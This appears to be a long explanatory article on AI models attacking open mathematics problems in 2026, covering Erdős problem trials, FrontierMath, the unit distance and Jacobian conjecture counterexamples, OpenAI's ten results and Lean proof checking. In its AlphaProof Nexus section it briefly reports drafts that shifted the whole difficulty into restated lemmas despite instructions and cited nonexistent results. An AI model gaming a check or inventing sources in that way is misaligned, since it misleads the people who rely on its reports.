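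Ten questions are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, seven correct answers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The rise from five correct answers to seven for OpenAI's models could therefore be chance, particularly since the questions changed between rounds. Each system had only one run, so technical faults affected the results. Besides the error that lost ProofCouncil a problem in the second round, timeouts corrupted part of Momus's run.

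The 24-hour limit may have held back some systems. ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot both used about 23 hours in the second round, whereas ChatGPT needed less than six hours for the nine problems with recorded times. The time and page limits also restrict the trials to questions with fairly short proofs, so they provide little evidence about how AI systems would perform on projects that take months or years.

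### FrontierMath Open Problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems contains only unsolved problems, so a model can't find the answers in the literature. For each problem, Epoch writes a program, called a *verifier*, that checks proposed solutions. Epoch launched a pilot version on 27 January 2026 and had expanded the set to 50 problems by 31 July. It runs each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens per run. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts in the headline results.

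One of the problems was to find a 668 × 668 Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can easily check a grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to search. Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude.

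The number of problems credited to AI depends on how Epoch AI counts collaborations. On 11 August, according to its *FrontierMath* log, Epoch credited another solved problem, about a symmetry group called M23, to humans because it wasn't clear that AI had supplied the core ideas. One of the problem's solvers had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. In September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve autonomously, and applied it to several problems. Epoch recommends counting these as AI solutions when a comparison allows only two categories.

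Epoch also removed some problems from the set. One was the first that AI solved, a conjecture about hypergraphs from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. They had tried several times to prove it and failed, and Brian expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In July Epoch removed the problem because it decided it wasn't notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognize a correct solution, and another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check.

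OpenAI is the only organization that has bought access to the verifiers. This gives it an advantage, since it can check as many candidate solutions as it can afford to generate. Epoch has also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out a success rate.

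## Trials on Erdős's open problems

Paul Erdős left so many unsolved problems that researchers can test a model on hundreds of them at once. Google DeepMind published two such trials in 2026, and in both the model found something new for fewer than 3% of the problems it tried. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved five problems from a much harder selection, including one from 1931.

### What "open" means

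Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. No one had collected them in one place until Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website for them in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models better than other areas do.

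The site marks each problem as open or solved. Bloom warns there that "open" reflects his current belief, and that a solution may exist in papers he doesn't know about. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb that, in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

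Solutions are easy to miss because a paper can answer one of Erdős's questions without mentioning it. A passing remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall contains a counterexample to problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

### The October 2025 announcement

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems marked open. It had found the solutions in existing papers and hadn't solved the problems itself. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), along with ten others for which the model found published partial progress. They point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved, so the search was useful.

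Finding a forgotten proof is a different achievement from producing one. A model that reproves a known result needs mathematical skill to come up with an argument, but the result is not a new theorem. Only a proof of something nobody had proved before shows that a model can go beyond what experts have done.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

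A model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched their model's working for signs of copying and found none in the four results they classed as rediscoveries, but the model could still have absorbed the ideas in training. Proofs that seem new can also stay close to older ones. Barreto, who helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729, stresses that they closely follow earlier arguments by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

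### Gemini on 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia, which uses Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to 27. Specialists then studied those closely and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure whether a solution was new. In the end, 200 of the 212 answers got a definite grade. The other 12 didn't, for example because the question was too open-ended.

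| Stage | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Received a definite grade | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct as the question was meant | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

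A company could truthfully announce that its model gave 63 correct answers to open problems, or that it solved two. For someone who has to read the answers, the most important figure is that about two in three of the 200 were wrong, even after the verifier had filtered them. The success rate should be calculated out of all 700 problems. No human checked the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, so Aletheia may have found a few more correct proofs.

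The number of new results also fell over time, from as many as nine to five in the first public version of the study and four in the February version. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) repeats the figure of five. The count fell each time because somebody found a result already in the literature, not because a proof was wrong. Feng and colleagues treat four as an upper limit, and say that searching the literature and working out what each question meant took longer than checking the mathematics.

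They judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Problem 1051, the most substantial, asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow fast enough. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's first proof, but the fifth objected that it relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems". The five couldn't agree, so the team published a proof from another run. Barreto later formalized it in Lean.

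### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some of these questions contained mistakes from Bloom's website or from Erdős himself. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one because nobody had given it the website's definitions.

Problem 654 shows how much the wording can matter. The problem is whether, given n points in a plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no, with a counterexample that puts half of the points on the horizontal axis, at ±2, ±4, ±8 and so on, and half on the vertical axis, at ±3, ±9, ±27 and so on. Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ, so it has only n/4 different distances to the n/2 points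 on the horizontal axis. Even if its distances to the points on its own axis are all different, its total is less than 3n/4. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis. A circle through four of the points would require a product of two powers of 2 to equal a product of two powers of 3, which is impossible.

The counterexample answers the question as it appeared on the site. But elsewhere Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, and the counterexample puts all its points on two lines. Aletheia also attempted the version with that requirement but got it wrong, so Feng and colleagues counted the result as partial.

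Some misstatements are much harder to notice. For problem 75, the site had accurately copied a question that Erdős himself had misstated in a 1995 paper. Aletheia correctly answered the misstated question using a theorem published in 2020, and the team learned of the mistake only from outside experts.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's second trial required proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Copies of Gemini draft proofs in Lean, leaving placeholders for steps they can't yet prove, and revise the drafts using Lean's error messages. They can send a missing step to AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier olympiad system. Other models rank the drafts so the system can build on the most promising ones.

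The system proved or disproved nine (2.5%) of the statements, and Lean accepted all nine proofs. But some statements cover only part of a problem or a variant of it, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to seven problems, of which only four were clearly resolved (26, 125, 152 and 846). For problem 12, the system settled two of three parts, and for problem 138 it proved only a variant.

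Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers: those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. A simple count can't rule this out, since there are more than enough pairs to cover every number. The system used the fact that some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4. Suppose one of each is close to N. The numbers below N in the first set then go up to only about N/2, and those in the second to about N/3, so almost no sums fall between 5N/6 and N. Similar gaps at many scales thin out the sums until their *lower density*, the lowest value that their share of the whole numbers keeps approaching as the range grows, is zero.

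The formal statement still has to match what Erdős meant, which isn't always clear. The first part of problem 741 asks whether you can always divide a set A, whose sums of pairs have positive density, into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Erdős didn't specify which kind of density he meant, and the answer depends on it. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the system proved the statement for *upper density*, the highest share that a set keeps returning to, and disproved it for exact density, which requires the share to settle on one value. The site now lists the problem as solved, although the question is still open for lower density.

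*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that supplied the 353 statements, suggests a partial safeguard. The collection includes easy special cases and known variants alongside the open problems. If a model disproves a special case or variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

The failed attempts resembled those in First Proof. The system often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other drafts it relied on "established results" that didn't exist. None of these drafts passed Lean's check.

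Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but that leaves out the cost of finding which problems the system could solve. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement solved. A simpler version of the system, with only Gemini and Lean, later also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Versions with smaller models solved none. The quality of the language model therefore seems to have mattered more than the elaborate search, at least for these nine.

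### How many problems AI has solved

In February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed all the new results they knew of that language models had found autonomously. The list had eight complete solutions and two partial ones, and many more followed. Tao's public wiki sorts AI contributions into categories, since some are new proofs and others are literature searches or translations into Lean.

The site's totals include human work. According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the site listed 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved on 17 October 2026, and 318 problems had solutions in Lean. That was 93 more resolved problems than Feng and colleagues had reported, a rise of about 11 a month. From January 2024 to August 2025, before models contributed much, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or five to six a month. The pace has therefore roughly doubled, but AI may not account for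 all the increase. Bloom added 42 problems during the later period, some of which may already have had solutions, and the publicity attracted more people to the site.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects claims from AI-assisted papers. Its list includes many Erdős problems, but the paper warns against treating the list as a definitive count of open problems solved by AI.

### Were the problems easy?

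Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, with the possible exception of problem 1051. This also explains why so many of the "new" results turned out to be old. A mathematician who proved one of them in passing might not have thought it worth publishing. Bloom has similarly criticized using the whole list as a benchmark, because many of the problems solved by AI needed only small changes to well-known techniques and had been forgotten until the website made them popular.

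Models had an advantage on these problems more because they tried all 700 than because they were better at mathematics. No specialist had spent a week doing that, and few would know enough about every area to do so. The trials therefore show that a model can work through a long list and find the easy problems, which is useful, but not that it can solve problems experts have tried and failed to solve.

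Individual problems provide better evidence for that. In 2026 Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The problem concerns a limit on the size of sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Leading mathematicians had failed to solve it, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price couldn't check the answer alone, but specialists including Tao and Jared Lichtman later wrote a paper about the result with Price and Barreto. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a complete Lean proof.

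Bloom also considers three other problems solved by AI to have been famous in their fields, with many papers and partial results behind them: problem 90 (the unit distance conjecture), problem 146 and problem 183. Bloom calls their solution a "watershed moment".

For a systematic test, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős before any model had tried them under the benchmark's rules. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra officially solved two within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, all with computer-checked proofs. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

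One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

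Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, some more reliably than others. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, one of which cost only $47, and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It failed on the other 63, although 56 of them got two to five completed attempts. A single run can therefore miss a problem the model can solve, but repeated runs didn't help with most of the list.

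A problem that specialists couldn't solve can also have a short proof. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns networks of points joined by lines, called *graphs*. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected graph without loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof counts the lines from the first point in each possible ordering of the points, then adds up the counts. If the graph has m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. If some tree is missing, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!, so m can't exceed (k − 2)n/2. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

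Bloom considers Astra's proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. The problem is to determine which growth rates are possible for the number of lines a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. Bloom expects it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to the large amount of existing research.

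## Single open problems solved by AI and checked by specialists

Between May and August 2026, models settled several problems that specialists had failed to resolve for decades. A well-documented success shows that a model can settle such a problem, but not how often models succeed.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. When Erdős posed the problem in 1946, he got more pairs by counting grid points that were a longer distance apart. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart. The distance √65 is useful because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking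 the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances.

The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbors, so 5 gives 8, 5 × 13 gives 16, and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But the primes get larger, so the distance grows and the grid must grow too. Erdős's grid therefore gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a constant c. The c/log log n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same was true of the extra part of the exponent for every arrangement. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

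OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof didn't give a value for δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, obtained about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from a simplified version, and Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014. By July the best value was about 0.036. A 1984 result shows that δ can't exceed 1/3, and nobody has ruled out 1/3 itself.

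These results are about growth rates, and the arrangements are too large for anyone to draw. If c is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and constant factors are ignored, an exponent of 1.036 beats Erdős's grid only when n has more than about 100 million digits.

### From the grid to higher dimensions

The construction turns a small advantage into a large one by repeating it in many dimensions. *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) illustrates this with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Adding pairs of its members gives 26 different results, while subtracting them gives 25. If you take lists of d numbers from the set and add or subtract them position by position, you get 26ᵈ different sums and 25ᵈ different differences. The ratio of sums to differences is then 1.04ᵈ, which grows without limit as d increases.

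Applying this to the unit distance problem requires a version that returns to the plane. Points on Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Larger number systems use more whole numbers for each element. For example, a system with elements of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3 uses four, so the system's *degree* is 4.

Terence Tao gives a rough count in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. The count uses t primes, all of size about T, and a number system of degree D. In the best case, each prime splits into D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs. There are 2^(Dt/2) ways to choose one factor from each pair and multiply them together, and all the products have the same length. Each point therefore has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbors at that distance. The arrangement needs about n =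 T^(Dt/2) points, so the number of neighbors is roughly n^(log 2/log T).

Erdős's grid has D = 2, so the only way to get more neighbors is to use more primes. This makes T larger and the exponent smaller. The model kept the primes fixed and increased D, so T and the exponent stayed the same.

In the larger systems, numbers may factor in more than one way, which reduces the number of usable products. The model therefore used Golod–Shafarevich towers, infinite sequences of number systems that specialists already knew well. In these towers, the loss grows slowly enough for the gain to outweigh it. The final step projects the high-dimensional points onto the plane while keeping the unit distances.

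Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper to the proof, explains why experts could miss this. The obvious generalization replaces Erdős's number system with another fixed one, but every fixed system gives essentially the same bound as the grid, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

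### What the nine mathematicians found

According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof before it went to outsiders. The nine outside mathematicians had different roles. Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew about Golod–Shafarevich towers, and he was soon convinced it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail and wrote about what the result shows about AI.

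The group also published its own complete proof, which is a few pages long. The model's proof had used many primes, but Sawin noticed that one was enough, and in one version of the simplified proof that prime is 101. A complete Lean proof followed in plby's *Erdos90*, so the disproof no longer depends on people checking it by reading.

The theorem is new, but Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work by number theorists, including a paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers of number systems. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, criticized the model's paper for not citing closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author who left out that work hadn't known about it, but they can't assume the same of a model.

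There is strong evidence that the model produced the result autonomously. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training or search software for mathematics, that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, noticed that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true.

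This choice matters for the comparison with experts. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but Bloom thinks most of them were trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false. Few people who worked on the problem would also have known the necessary number theory. Wood thinks the nine authors could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. This is plausible but impossible to test now. Wood adds that nobody would have had a reason to bring such a group together.

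Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. Learning that it was a disproof "came as a big relief", because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a model might find a counterexample by trying many things. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third hint, which is to use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related result on distinct distances would need many more hints.

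Even so, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. Bloom was more reserved about what it taught geometers, since it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* similarly quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

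### The Jacobian conjecture

A much shorter argument settled the next famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It is about rules that use polynomials, which are expressions built by addition and multiplication, to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Another polynomial rule reverses it by turning (x, y) into (x, y − x²).

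A rule with three inputs and three outputs has nine *partial derivatives*, each giving the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. The *Jacobian determinant* is a number calculated from the 3 × 3 table of these rates. When the inputs are real numbers, its size is the factor by which the rule stretches a tiny volume. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the rule is reversible near that point, because nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses the original for every input.

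On 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in a post on X that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. Tao writes it out in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z as the inputs, the three outputs are:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
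- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs give the same output, so no rule can recover the input from the output. You can check the three inputs by hand:

| Input (x, y, z) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

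The determinant takes more work, but a symmetry shortens the calculation. If you double x, halve y and quarter z, then f₁ is a quarter of what it was, f₂ is half and f₃ is double. The inputs and outputs are rescaled by the same overall factor, so the determinant doesn't change. The same holds for factors other than 2, which means that any point where x isn't zero can be moved to x = 1. When x = 1 and y = 0, the table of rates is:

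| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 3z | 1 |
| f₂ | 3z | 1 + 6z | 3 |
| f₃ | 2 − 3z | −3 | −1 |

Expanding along the top row gives (18z − 18z²) + (18z² − 18z − 2), which is −2 for every z. Other values of y produce more terms, which also cancel. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of computer algebra that do the full calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic, Claude or a specialist to accept that the counterexample is correct.

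The same example works in every higher dimension if you add more inputs and leave them unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. The two-dimensional case is still open.

### Why nobody found it by brute force

Checking this one rule is easy, but there are far too many possible rules to search. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a rule made from three of them has 360. Its determinant can have degree 18 and therefore 1,330 coefficients. All except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) With so many more equations than unknowns, a random search has almost no chance of succeeding.

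The counterexample is less surprising once you see its structure, which *What's new* explains by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be factored this way in three ways, because any of the roots can belong to the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore have the same product, just as three inputs have the same output in the counterexample. But a small change to a pair moves the roots only slightly, so you can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor as long as it stays separate from the other two. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near any such pair, but not overall.

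The pairs lie in a space with too many dimensions, so the argument restricts them to a three-dimensional slice. The slice has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and most slices aren't. Tao shows by calculation that one slice works but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

Other explanations appeared quickly. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) later reached essentially the same rule, starting from x + x²y + x³z as one of the outputs. A person could apparently have found the counterexample with fairly elementary methods, although nobody had in 87 years.

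It is less clear how much of the work Claude did on its own. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the rule. This account is less detailed than that of the unit distance proof, which people describe as a single attempt by the model. The counterexample is certainly correct and apparently new, but on this evidence it is safer to say it was found with AI than by AI on its own.

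### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of the model it launched in September as GPT-6 Astra. The descriptions below simplify the list in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions |
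| Binary and spherical codes | Much lower limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | A group that simpler, finite groups can't approximate |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof: certain groups can't always be recovered from an algebra built from them |
| Arithmetic circuits | A higher minimum for the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant |
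| Quantum parallel repetition | A proof that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | A proof that even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a lattice is hard to compute |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is its only interior grid point, in every dimension |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | A much higher minimum for the size of network that forces a triangle of one color (Erdős problem 183) |
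| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two conjectures about forbidden patterns in networks (Erdős problems 146 and 180) |

The model produced the mathematical arguments. People then worked with it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for correctness but didn't claim authorship, because they thought this would misrepresent how the results were found. The computer-checked proofs are strong evidence that the results are correct.

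Several of the ten results are general theorems, which makes it harder to dismiss models as good only at finding counterexamples. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes Gowers as writing in August that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples. The non-sofic group and the disproof of Connes's conjecture fit that description, but the results on quantum games and Ehrhart's conjecture each have to cover every possible case.

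Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition as a graduate student. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning falls at a polynomial rate as a game is repeated, but the exponential version remained open. The blogger thezvi includes Yuen's reaction to a proof by OpenAI's model Astra in a collection of responses, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem a month before the proof's release. Astra's proof builds on Yuen's paper and gets past the limits of its method, apparently using techniques familiar to specialists in other areas. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but didn't yet understand why the approach should have worked. The manuscript explains routine material at length but barely comments on the crucial step.

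Specialists also questioned how new some of the arguments were. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller co-wrote, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own, which Miller considers plagiarism. The non-sofic group result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but that the company's publicity exaggerated. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and planned small updates to the paper. These complaints concern credit and the originality of the methods, and don't show that anyone had already proved the main results.

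### Failed attempts and repeated runs

OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the published prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read this as $2,000 per problem and asked how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without finding a solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that it had tried and failed to solve other major problems, and said it hadn't spent much on each. Harvey (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that OpenAI didn't disclose the number of failures or their cost.

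Astra's success rate and cost per solution depend on how many problems OpenAI tried, which is unknown. If OpenAI tried 20, Astra solved half of them. If it tried 1,000 at $200 each, the success rate was 1% and each solution cost $20,000, including failed attempts. The FrontierMath Erdős trial, which did count failures, cost at least $44,000 per solution, but its problems may have been harder or easier than OpenAI's.

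*OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (ypyl, 2026) reports that in later runs, OpenAI's model reached the unit distance proof in up to 48% of attempts when it had more computing time. After the August release, Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it solved five within 24 hours. Alpöge thought only the solution to Ehrhart's conjecture used basically the same argument as Astra's, which suggests that Claude wasn't simply repeating OpenAI's proofs.

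These runs make it unlikely that the original successes were flukes. But people chose the problems because a model had already solved them, so neither 48% nor five out of ten estimates how often a model would solve an open problem picked in advance.

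## What a computer-checked proof establishes

A computer-checked proof is the best evidence that a theorem is true, and in 2026 AI made such proofs quick to produce. But the formal statement may not match the theorem people care about, and the accompanying paper may contain a different argument that no computer has checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean stores a proof as a piece of data, called a *proof term*, whose form depends on the statement. For example, a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k, so a proof that 6 is even consists of a value for k, which is 3, and a proof that 6 = 3 + 3. The kernel computes 3 + 3, gets 6 and accepts the proof. If the value were 4, the kernel would get 8 and reject it.

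You prove a general statement by writing a function. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, you write a function that takes any two numbers of the form k + k and m + m and returns k + m, along with a proof that (k + m) + (k + m) equals their sum. The kernel checks the function once, and the theorem then holds for every pair of even numbers. The proof of a hard theorem is a very large term built from pieces like these, and the kernel applies the same rules to each piece.

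People and models rarely write these terms directly. They write short commands, called *tactics*, and other parts of Lean expand the commands into a full term. Those parts are large and may have bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty term they produce. Lean's creator, de Moura, calls the part that builds the terms "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

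The kernel's rules come from *type theory*, an alternative to set theory as a foundation for mathematics. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, describes their connection in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Both theories were responses to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Type theory avoids the paradox by treating such a definition as a syntax error. In a 1997 paper, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets.

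### From 20 work-years to 11 days

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. According to Hales, its formal proof took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Autoformalization became practical much more recently. In September 2025, a system from Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to help whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

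| Project | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, written by people | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
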